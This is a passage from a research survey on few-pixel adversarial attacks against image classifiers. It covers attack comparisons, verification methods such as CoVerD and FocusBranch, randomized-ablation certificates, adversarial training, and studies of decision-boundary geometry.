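GRS was clearly weaker than the full test only in the setting in the third row. σ-zero's results are weak partly because it minimises the number of changed colour values rather than changed pixels, so three changes in one pixel count the same as three changes spread over three pixels.

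GRS uses 30,000 forward runs per image, compared with up to 70,000 for the full test. On CIFAR-10, it took 138 to 166 seconds per 1,000 images, compared with 527 to 699 seconds for the three attacks when each ran on every image. An earlier version of GRS with almost the same budget as the full test was significantly stronger than the test in eight of the 13 CIFAR-10 settings and about equal in four.

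The gradient contributes less to these results than the acceptance rule. In five CIFAR-10 settings, removing the gradient entirely from the earlier version raised robust accuracy by 1.3 to 5.9 percentage points, much less than accepting every swap did. The comparison with Sparse-RS also gives GRS an advantage, because both take 10,000 steps but each GRS step requires three times as much computation.

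An attacker with full access therefore has little reason to use an evolutionary search. An attacker who sees only the class scores cannot run GRS but can use either Sparse-RS or SA-MOO. There is a slight case for SA-MOO if the number of changed pixels matters.

Attackers can also avoid querying the target by building the image on a network of their own. In Zhong and Liu's tests with 20 pixels on CIFAR-10, sparse-PGD's images fooled a second network 40% to 57% of the time, compared with 28% to 37% for Sparse-RS. On ImageNet, even with about 10% of the pixels changed, the best method in *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks* fooled other convolutional networks only 42% of the time on average, and gradient attacks fooled them at most 20% of the time.

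### Proving that no attack exists

Attacks, evolutionary or not, can only lower the estimate of a network's robust accuracy. To establish a lower bound on that accuracy, a verifier must prove for each image that no allowed change alters the label. The proof has to cover every set of k pixels and every colour, including the intermediate colours that most few-pixel attacks skip. A 28 by 28 image has 1.6 × 10¹⁰ sets of four pixels, 2.4 × 10¹² sets of five and 3.2 × 10¹⁴ sets of six.

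Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs*, reduce this number by checking larger groups of pixels, called blocks. If no change to a block of 34 pixels can alter the label, then no change to any four of those pixels can either. The verifier needs enough blocks for every set of k pixels to lie inside at least one of them, which mathematicians call a covering design. For example, seven pixels form 21 pairs, but these seven blocks of three contain them all:

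```
{1,2,4}  {2,3,5}  {3,4,6}  {4,5,7}  {1,5,6}  {2,6,7}  {1,3,7}
```

Larger blocks mean fewer checks, but each check is more likely to fail. For one handwritten digit and a budget of four pixels, the verifier CoVerD could use either 137,561 blocks averaging 41 pixels or 292,561 blocks averaging 34. It used the smaller blocks because about 94% of blocks with 34 pixels passed, compared with 66% of those with 41.

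A failed check doesn't mean that an attack exists, because the check uses a simplified model of the network that overestimates the effect of changing the pixels. CoVerD divides the block into smaller ones and checks those. If a block of only k pixels still fails, a slower exact solver either proves it safe or finds an adversarial image. The digit took 659,326 checks and about 23 minutes on eight graphics processors. With six pixels, CoVerD completed some proofs within 42 minutes.

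CoVerD's checks allow all 34 pixels in a block to change at once, although the attacker may change only four. In *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*, Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) accounted for the four-pixel limit within each block, which made the verifier 1.24 to 7.07 times as fast on its hardest tests.

*FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest verifier, which can also fix the positions of some changed pixels and let the rest be anywhere in the image. It finds a linear lower bound on the margin, calculates how far each pixel could reduce that bound, and adds up the largest reductions that the budget allows. If the bound starts at 2.0 and the worst allowed pixels can reduce it by only 1.6 in total, the label is safe. If they could reduce it by 2.0 or more, the verifier would fix another pixel or use smaller blocks.

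On images of digits and clothing that the σ-zero attack had failed to break, FocusBranch proved robustness to changes of up to five pixels in 641 of 740 cases, with a limit of 30 minutes per image. The 2025 verifier did so in 375 cases and CoVerD in 100. Together, the attack and the proofs give a range for the true robust accuracy. The table shows this range for 100 digits and one network, before and after training against few-pixel changes.

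| Pixels | Before training: proved robust | Before: unbroken by attack | After training: proved robust | After: unbroken by attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 91 | 91 | 89 | 89 |
| 4 | 81 | 82 | 80 | 80 |
| 5 | 47 | 68 | 61 | 70 |
| 6 | 13 | 59 | 29 | 60 |

At three pixels, the share of images proved robust equals the share that survived the attack, so the attack found every image that any method could have broken. At six pixels, the robust accuracy of the network's first version could be anywhere from 13% to 59%. Training hardly changed the attack's results but made the network easier to verify, so a network with more images proved robust does not necessarily resist more attacks.

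These results also leave almost nothing more for a better evolutionary search to find on small networks. Of the cases that no known attack had broken, Deng and colleagues proved 99.8% robust at three pixels, on 13 networks, and 98.8% at four pixels, on 11 of those networks. There is no comparable evidence for larger networks. On CIFAR-10, they tested only ten images at three pixels, and proved four of the five unbroken cases robust.

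### Certificates from random views

*Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) obtains guarantees for larger images by changing how the classifier works. The method classifies many copies of an image, each with all but a small random selection of pixels hidden, and returns the most common label.

An attacker can influence only the views that contain a changed pixel. If the image has d pixels, each view keeps s of them and the attacker changes k, then the share of views that contain at least one changed pixel is

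Δ = 1 − C(d − k, s) / C(d, s),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If a label wins more than a share of ½ + Δ of the votes, it keeps its majority even if the attacker turns every affected view against it.

For a CIFAR-10 image with 25 changed pixels and views of 25 pixels, Δ is about 0.46, so the winning label needs about 96.5% of the votes. With views of 50 pixels, Δ is about 0.72, and even a unanimous vote is not enough. The measurements in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (2020) match this. With 25-pixel views, the method classified 68.28% of unaltered images correctly and certified 13.28% against any change to 25 pixels. With 50-pixel views, accuracy rose to 74.68%, but the method certified no images.

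Levine and Feizi report a median certificate of eight pixels on handwritten digits and 16 on ImageNet. The attacks they tried on the digits needed a median of about 31 pixels, so the true limit could be well above the certified one. Their certificates apply to the voting classifier, not the original network, and classifying one image takes many runs. The guarantees hold only with a chosen confidence, such as 95%, because the method estimates the vote from a sample of views. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (2024) notes that a later, more complicated analysis gives tighter certificates for the same kind of classifier.

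### Training against few-pixel attacks

The most effective way to make an ordinary network resist these attacks is to attack it during training and teach it the correct labels for the altered images. Training against dense attacks helps only a little. On the CIFAR-10 test images, with attacks allowed to change up to 20 pixels, Zhong and Liu measured robust accuracies of 5% to 7% for networks trained against small ℓ∞ changes and 5% to 14% for those trained against small ℓ2 changes. Training against attacks that limit the sum of all changes, which tend to be fairly sparse, gave about 17%.

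The attack used in training also has to be strong. A network trained against PGD₀ had a robust accuracy of 61.1% under PGD₀ but only 4.5% under sparse-AutoAttack. Zhong and Liu therefore trained with 20 steps of sparse-PGD. Random search is unsuitable because it achieves little in so few steps. Zhong and Liu's two networks, sAT and sTRADES, had robust accuracies of 36.2% and 61.7%. sTRADES balances accuracy on the original images against stable predictions under attack. It classified 89.8% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 93.9% for an ordinary network.

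Training with a single-step attack would take less computation. In *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025) found that such attacks choose poor pixel positions, so the network learns to resist them without becoming robust to stronger attacks. Softer training labels and a loss that balances accuracy with robustness reduced this problem and narrowed the gap with multi-step training.

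Another test in *Sparse-PGD* casts doubt on the robust accuracy of sTRADES. The three-attack test lowered it to 46.7% with two patches of 3 by 3 pixels. The two patches cover at most 18 pixels, so the test with 20 scattered pixels, which gave 61.7%, also allowed every one of these alterations. The patch result is even lower than the 56.3% that GRS and the standard test reached together on a smaller set of images.

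The difference is much larger on ImageNet-100, which has 100 of the ImageNet classes. An sAT network had a robust accuracy of 61.2% against attacks on 200 scattered pixels, but only 10.0% against two patches of 10 by 10 pixels, which also total 200 pixels. If both tests used the same network, as the identical accuracy on unaltered images suggests, the scattered attacks missed most of the images that they could have broken. Botocan and colleagues' evolutionary search was also less effective on ALIGN with scattered pixels than with patches. A test of few-pixel robustness should therefore include patches that fit within the pixel budget, whichever search method it uses.

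## What few-pixel attacks show about decision boundaries

Each successful attack finds a point on the wrong side of a decision boundary. Few-pixel attacks search different parts of image space than dense attacks do, so they provide different evidence about where the boundary lies and how it curves.

### Slices and balls

A dense attack with a limit on ℓ2 size searches a small ball around the image, so it can move a short distance in any direction. A few-pixel attack can move only along the axes of the pixels it changes, but it can go as far as the valid range allows.

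For greyscale images, the slices that Su and colleagues describe are lines for one pixel and planes for two. A colour pixel has three values, so a one-pixel attack on a CIFAR-10 image searches 1,024 three-dimensional boxes that all meet at the original image. A two-pixel attack searches 523,776 six-dimensional boxes.

How close an image is to the decision boundary depends on how distance is measured. For example, the brightness of two pixels, A and B, can be plotted on the horizontal and vertical axes of a square, each from 0 to 1. If an image is at (0.1, 0.5) and the boundary is a vertical line at 0.9, the shortest path to the boundary is 0.8 long, most of the width of the square, but it requires changing only pixel A.

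Another image is near the top right corner, at (0.9, 0.9), and a diagonal boundary cuts off the tip of that corner along the line where the two brightnesses add up to 1.95. Raising both pixels by 0.075 reaches the boundary, a distance of 0.11. Raising only one cannot reach it, because that pixel would need a brightness of 1.05. The corner image is therefore much closer to the boundary than the left-edge image by ℓ2 size, but one pixel further away by ℓ0 size.

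### Which classes lie one pixel away

In the original one-pixel experiments, changing a single pixel was enough to change the predicted label of 23% to 35% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images. For those images, the decision boundary passes through at least one of the 1,024 boxes, each of which contains all the images that can be made by recoloring one particular pixel.

An image often lies within a few-pixel change of more than one decision boundary. On the noisier Kaggle images, Su and colleagues could move each image into an average of 1.9, 2.3 and 1.7 wrong classes on their three networks. The targeted success rates on the original test set imply an average of only 0.3 to 0.5 wrong classes per image, or 1.4 to 1.8 for each image that the attack could fool at all. At the extreme, the attack could get one picture of a dog classified as any of the nine other classes, each with nearly 100% confidence.

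Few-pixel attacks succeed much more easily between some pairs of classes than others. Changing a single pixel often made a classifier label a cat as a dog, but hardly ever as an automobile. Such changes were usually about equally common in both directions, but there were a few exceptions. On the Network in Network model, ships from the Kaggle set were easy to turn into other classes, but other images rarely became ships. On the original test set, ships often became airplanes, but the reverse was rare.

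Su and colleagues suggest that this asymmetry depends on the shape of a class's region and where its images lie within it. If the ship region is long and thin and its images lie close to the edge, a short move takes a ship image out of the region, but a move from elsewhere is unlikely to end inside it. The exceptions differed between networks, and on the All Convolutional Network they included deer. They therefore seem to come from how a particular network divides the space rather than from anything about ships.

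These patterns are weaker evidence about the geometry of decision boundaries than they look. CIFAR-10 networks tend to confuse cats with dogs even on unaltered images, so the margin between those two classes is often small, and almost any kind of attack would cross that boundary first. The counts on the original test set are also small. The targeted attacks on Network in Network succeeded about 130 times across 90 ordered pairs of classes, an average of between one and two successes per pair. The Kaggle results include about eight times as many successes, but many of those images were already damaged.

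Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that adversarial images are caused by many small changes adding up. Su and colleagues also argue that this accumulation may not be necessary to explain adversarial images. One-pixel attacks show that an image can cross a decision boundary without it. They don't count against the idea that networks behave almost linearly, because a linear function's output also changes a lot when one input with a large weight changes by a large amount.

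### How flat the boundary is

SparseFool, the gradient-based attack by Modas and colleagues, relies on the boundary being nearly flat. Earlier studies had found that its mean curvature, the average amount of bending over all directions along the surface, is low near natural images. A flat plane can then stand in for the boundary, and finding a sparse change that reaches a plane is easy. The attack works as follows:

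1. Run DeepFool, a dense attack, to find a nearby point on the boundary.
2. Use the gradients at that point to calculate w, the direction perpendicular to the boundary.
3. Take the colour value with the largest weight in w and move it far enough to reach the plane. If it hits the end of the valid range first, leave it there and continue with the value that has the next largest weight.
4. Check the label. If it hasn't changed, repeat the process from the altered image with a new plane.

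If the decision boundary were perfectly flat, the attack would need only one round. Modas and colleagues found that it often needs more, because the boundary is flat only locally and a sparse change can move the image out of the flat area.

The approximation is still useful. SparseFool fooled four ImageNet networks on every image while changing a median of 0.14% to 0.29% of the pixels. But SparseFool misses much sparser solutions. On two CIFAR-10 networks, it changed a median of 11 and 13 pixels, while the one-pixel attack, when allowed more pixels until it succeeded, needed about two or fewer on a sample of 100 images.

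Many of the nearest points where changing a few pixels crosses the decision boundary lie outside the valid range of pixel values. A simpler version of SparseFool, which ignores this range, fooled a VGG-16 network on almost every ImageNet picture by changing about 19 pixels on average. When Modas and colleagues clipped the values to the valid range, only 13% of the attacks still worked. SparseFool itself, which keeps values within the range from the start, changed a median of about 90 pixels on the same network.

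Measurements of single pixels seem to contradict the idea of a flat boundary. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* compared the actual effect of a full pixel change on the margin with the effect predicted from the gradient. The correlation was only 0.10 to 0.28 on nine adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks and −0.21 to 0.04 on five ImageNet networks.

The two findings can both be true. If a surface has curvature κ in some direction, it departs from its tangent plane by about κt²/2 over a step of length t in that direction. Turning a black pixel white is a step of 1.73, about seven times as long as a dense step of 0.25, so the same curvature produces a departure about 48 times as large.

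Mean curvature can also be small where the boundary bends strongly. The boundary of a CIFAR-10 classifier has 3,071 dimensions. If it bends in only ten of them, the mean curvature is 0.3% of the average across those ten, and equal bends in opposite directions cancel out.

Pixel effects can be nearly additive even when the decision boundary is curved. Two pixels can contribute independently to the margin even if the margin varies in a strongly nonlinear way with each pixel's colour. A swap search with greedy acceptance can exploit this additivity without a flat boundary, whereas SparseFool relies on a plane that roughly matches the boundary.

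### Distances and curvature in 50 directions

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed measurements of the boundary's shape in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*. For each of 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 test images, they searched for the smallest dense change, measured by ℓ2 norm, that altered the label. They then searched for the smallest such change at right angles to the first, then the smallest at right angles to both, and so on for up to 50 directions per image. They tested ordinarily and adversarially trained versions of two architectures, a ResNet-50 and a larger WideResNet.

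The next table shows how many of the images had a boundary within a given distance along the first and tenth of these directions. The figures are converted from the published accuracies of one ordinary network and one adversarially trained network.

| ℓ2 distance | Ordinary, 1st direction | Ordinary, 10th direction | Adversarially trained, 1st direction | Adversarially trained, 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
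| 0.1 | 46% | 12% | 5% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 89% | 12% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 28% | 4% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 60% | 19% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 97% | 81% |

For most images, the ordinary network's boundary is almost as close in the tenth direction as in the first. Paiton and colleagues also tested 100 random mixtures of the directions for each image and found that the distance to the boundary usually grows smoothly between the directions. They conclude that adversarial images fill large continuous regions. This counts against Szegedy and colleagues' suggestion that such images are isolated and extremely improbable, and against explanations based on sharp spikes in the boundary.

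The distances are upper bounds, since each search may have missed a shorter route. The results for random mixtures also exclude mixtures whose boundary points fell outside the valid range of pixel values. At least 40% of the mixtures remained for the ordinary network and at least 60% for the adversarially trained one.

To measure curvature, Paiton and colleagues used 50 of the images and ten directions per image. At every boundary point they tested, the boundary curved towards the image in some directions and away from it in others. Near images, the ordinary networks' boundaries curved away on average, and adversarial training made them flatter. The boundaries curved much more along the adversarial directions than along random ones. SparseFool's flat approximation of the boundary is therefore least accurate in some of the directions that matter most to a dense attack.

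They also recorded which wrong classes lay nearby. On the ordinary ResNet-50, ships had some of the most varied neighbouring classes and cars the least varied. This fits the finding that a single pixel easily moved ships into other classes on Network in Network, but there were only ten images per class and the network was different. Adversarial training made the neighbours more varied for eight of the ten classes on the ResNet-50, but only six on the WideResNet.

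These results all concern dense directions, so they bear only indirectly on the axis-parallel slices that few-pixel attacks search. On average, 50 perpendicular directions in a 3,072-dimensional space contain 50/3,072, or 1.6%, of the squared length of a step along one axis. Turning a black pixel white therefore moves the image about 0.22 within the 50 measured directions and about 1.72 outside them. The ordinary network's boundary usually lies at a distance similar to 0.22, but the much larger movement outside the measured directions could help the attack or undo its effect.

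The linear model of the margin treats the boundary as flat. If the boundary is at an ℓ2 distance d from the image and all n values have equal weight, an attacker who moves each chosen value by t toward the boundary needs to change d√n/t of them. For a CIFAR-10 image with d = 0.25 and room to move each value by t = 0.5, that is 28 values, or about nine pixels. With d = 1, it is 111 values, or 37 pixels. Real weights are unequal, and the attacker can choose the pixels with large ones, so fewer pixels should be enough.

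Measured results roughly match this calculation. Attacks succeed on almost every image against an ordinary CIFAR-10 network by changing five to ten pixels, and on most images against networks trained to resist small ℓ2 changes by changing 20. The calculation suggests that few-pixel attacks on CIFAR-10 can work without any special weakness to individual pixels if the decision boundary is close to the image in Euclidean distance and doesn't bend too far away.

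### Why roughly as many changes as classes can be enough

Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples*, offer a different geometric argument, which applies to targeted attacks and does not assume the boundary is close.

The argument begins with 20 flat boundaries that cut the space of inputs into more than a million cells. To get from one cell to another, an input has to end up on the correct side of all 20. Changing one input value moves the input towards the positive or negative side of every boundary at once. The pattern of directions is fixed for each value, except that lowering the value instead of raising it reverses them all. There are 2²⁰ possible patterns, so if they are random, the attacker needs about a million input values to choose from before one is likely to have the right pattern.

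Changing two values is far more powerful, because the attacker can also choose the ratio between the changes. Varying this ratio takes each pair through 40 different patterns. An input with 250 values has 31,125 pairs and therefore about 1.2 million patterns, more than needed. But many of these coincide, so in an experiment 250 values covered only about 35% of the possible patterns, though the share rose quickly with more values. Once the pattern is right, a large enough change in that direction always reaches the target cell.

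For neural networks, the argument uses the fact that a network with ReLU units, which replace negative numbers by zero, is piecewise linear. Its input space consists of many regions, and within each region the scores are a linear function of the input. Suppose the network has m classes and the attacker wants to give image x the same scores as some image y from the target class:

1. Draw a straight line from x to y and record how the m scores change along it.
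2. Go back to x and choose any m input values. Freeze all the others.
3. Within the current linear region, an m × m matrix describes how the chosen values affect the scores. Invert it to find the changes that make the scores follow the recorded path.
4. At the edge of the region, calculate the new matrix and continue until the scores match those of y.

The resulting image differs from x in only m values, however often the attacker has changed them, so the argument works for ℓ0 size but not for ℓ2 size, where the repeated changes would add up. The argument can fail at the edge of a region if the change computed from the matrix on the other side moves the image straight back. Changing one additional input value lets the attacker avoid this, so the predicted number of changed values becomes m + 1.

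Shamir and colleagues tested the method on a small network for handwritten digits, with one hidden layer and an accuracy of 95.72%. They chose the 11 pixels that vary most across the training images. Different changes to those pixels made the network's scores for a picture of a seven match those of each other digit. Many of the randomised attempts failed, and the method never succeeded with ten pixels. They did not prove that it always reaches its target, because it could in principle take ever smaller steps and stall.

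The argument's greatest weakness is that it allows input values of any size. Shamir and colleagues say that it does not apply directly to images, whose values have a fixed range, and SparseFool's results with and without clipping show how much that range can matter. They also conclude that adversarial training should not affect whether such changes exist, but when colours must be valid, it has a large effect on whether attacks find them. The argument's 11 colour values for ten classes would fit into four pixels. On one CIFAR-10 network trained against few-pixel changes, however, the strongest single attack left 58% of the test images correctly classified even when it could change 20 pixels, or 60 values.

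The prediction can also be far too high. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes it is 1,001 colour values, or at least 334 pixels, yet changing 50 pixels is enough to fool an ordinary network on almost every image. The prediction is for reproducing the whole list of scores, but an untargeted attack only has to make one wrong class score higher than the true one. The number of classes is a poor guide to how many pixels an attack needs.

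Shamir and colleagues compare their result with a 2018 theorem by Shafahi and colleagues, which keeps pixel values within the valid range but covers only untargeted attacks and requires a number of changes proportional to √n. Such theorems rely on the fact that most points in a large high-dimensional region lie close to its edge. Shamir and colleagues object that natural images may be a tiny, atypical part of a class's region. If these images all lie in the middle, a theorem about most points in the region doesn't explain why they are easy to attack.

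### Off the surface of natural images

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) proposes an explanation specific to natural images. Most points in the space of images look like noise, and natural images lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions, called the image manifold. The paper proposes that training bends the decision boundary around this surface in two phases. In a fast "clinging" phase, the boundary moves very close to the whole surface. In a slower "dimpling" phase, it develops shallow dents that put each training image on the correct side.

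If cat images lie just above the boundary and dog images just below it, moving a cat image a short distance straight down puts it in the region labelled "dog", although nothing there looks like a dog. This would explain why adversarial images are so close to the originals and why the changes look like noise. Adversarial training would then mainly deepen the dents in the boundary.

Shamir and colleagues approximated the surface with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and reconstructs it. They split dense adversarial changes into a part along the surface and a part perpendicular to it. In their examples, the perpendicular part alone was almost enough to change the label. The part along the surface made visual sense but barely affected the scores. When an attack turned an eight into a two, for instance, this part began to open the loops of the eight.

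The evidence for the two phases is less convincing. They are easy to see in toy examples with two or three dimensions. When a ResNet-50 was trained on CIFAR-10, the average distance between the test images and the boundary fell quickly at first and then fluctuated. But this distance was already small before training, as is common in high-dimensional spaces, so a clinging phase could not have reduced it much.

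*Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) disputes the assumption that adversarial images lie off the surface formed by natural images. It approximates this surface in two ways, one using a generative model, and reports that adversarial images on it fooled networks more often than those off it. Shamir and colleagues had found that attacks confined to the surface have to move an image much further. The results may differ partly because of how each study approximates the surface, whose exact shape is unknown, and partly because the 2022 paper measures success rates while Shamir and colleagues measured distances.

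Researchers also disagree about what adversarial changes contain. In a 2019 experiment, Ilyas and colleagues trained a new network only on adversarial images with the wrong labels, such as altered cats labelled as dogs, and it still classified many ordinary images correctly. They concluded that the changes contain real features of the target class that people don't notice. Shamir and colleagues instead explain the result geometrically. In their account, the altered images lie on a slightly shifted surface, and a boundary that bends around them to fit the wrong labels ends up close to the original network's.

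In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed adversarial images that are errors of one particular classifier. They do not fool other networks, and a new network learns nothing useful from them. This is a problem for any explanation meant to cover all adversarial images, probably including the geometric one, under which a new network should be able to learn from any image pushed across the boundary. Shamir and colleagues do not explain why adversarial images often fool several networks.

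Few-pixel changes may be closer to Nakkiran's examples. In tests by Modas and colleagues, SparseFool's changes for one ImageNet network fooled a second one only 8% to 28% of the time. Most of the changes were therefore specific to one network, but a new network might still learn something from them.

The dimpled manifold model covers only two-class problems and ℓ2 distances. Its surface has 10 to 100 times fewer dimensions than the image, so on average only 1% to 10% of the squared length of a single-pixel change lies along it. Few-pixel attacks therefore mostly move the image off the surface, as the model predicts for adversarial changes. But random noise also does this, and the model doesn't explain why changing one pixel fools the classifier while changing another doesn't.

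### How local the sensitivity is

The choice of pixel matters, and tests of neighbouring pixels show how precisely the attacker has to choose. In *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack*, Danilo Vargas and Jiawei Su took successful one-pixel attacks on CIFAR-10 images and applied the same colour change elsewhere in the image.

| Where the same change was applied | LeNet | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| one of the eight neighbouring pixels | 33.1% | 31.3% |
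| a random pixel | 4.9% | 3.1% |

The test covers 2,934 successful attacks on LeNet and 1,638 on ResNet, so sampling error is small. Moving the change by one pixel preserved its effect in about a third of cases, seven to ten times as often as moving it to a random position. This suggests that changes along the axes of neighbouring pixels often cross the decision boundary in similar ways.

Vargas and Su conclude that the vulnerable parts of a network are receptive fields, the patches of the image that its filters process, rather than individual pixels. That goes somewhat beyond the data, since about two thirds of the shifted changes failed, so the exact position still matters. Their explanation, that a filter responds the same way to a change anywhere in its patch, isn't correct, because a filter gives each position its own weight. Random pixels are also more likely to fall on the background.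 Moving the change by two, three and five pixels would show how quickly the effect fades and whether the distance matches the filter size.

The same paper introduces propagation maps, which trace a pixel's influence through the network. Vargas and Su run the original and the altered image through a ResNet and subtract the outputs of each layer. The map shows the largest difference across the layer's filters at each position. In one successful attack, the difference began as a small spot and spread until it strongly affected more than a quarter of the last layer.

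But failed attacks often look much the same. In two of them, the change spread just as strongly without changing the label. The network's confidence fell from 99% to 52% in one and only from 100% to 99% in the other. Averages over 318 successful and 682 failed attacks were also very similar. So spreading doesn't explain a wrong label. A convolutional network mixes neighbouring positions in every layer, so any local change tends to spread. The label depends on whether the change in the last layer favours another class, which these maps don't show.

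The clearest difference between successful and failed attacks was the position of the changed pixels. In successful attacks they clustered near the centre of the image, while in failed ones they tended to be further out. Objects in CIFAR-10 pictures are usually in the centre, so this may simply mean that changing the object works better than changing the background.

### What the search adds to the picture

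A map of attacked pixels also depends on the search that produced it. For example, Sparse-RS finds only boundary crossings at extreme colours, and SparseEvo finds only those that use colours from its starting image.

Modas and colleagues noticed that SparseFool often changed pixels around an animal's head, and that changes leading to the label "deer" sometimes resembled antlers. These patterns may show which features the network uses, but they also partly reflect the gradient, because SparseFool uses it to choose pixels. Finding the same patterns with Sparse-RS, which doesn't use gradients, would strengthen the evidence that the network uses those features.

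The colours of the pixels matter as well as their positions. Cameras do not normally record a bright green dot in the middle of grey fur. Training sets contain few such images, so a boundary crossing found this way is weak evidence of how the classifier treats natural variations of the picture.

A successful attack shows only that one particular change to the image crosses the decision boundary. It does not show how large the wrongly labelled region is, and slightly changing the colour of an altered pixel might restore the correct label. A failed attack does not prove that the image is robust, because the search may have missed a set of k pixels that would change the label. Except on small networks that verifiers can handle, nobody can yet distinguish an image with no such set from one whose sets are hard to find.

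Researchers could remove most of the search bias for single-pixel attacks by testing the eight extreme colours at every position in a CIFAR-10 image. This would map every single-pixel change to an extreme colour that alters the label, along with the new class. Comparing these maps across networks would show whether the clustering near the centre and the asymmetry between ships and airplanes come from the decision boundary or from differential evolution. For larger pixel budgets, testing random sets of pixels would give an unbiased estimate of how common harmful sets are, but on robust networks they may be too rare for a random sample to contain any.
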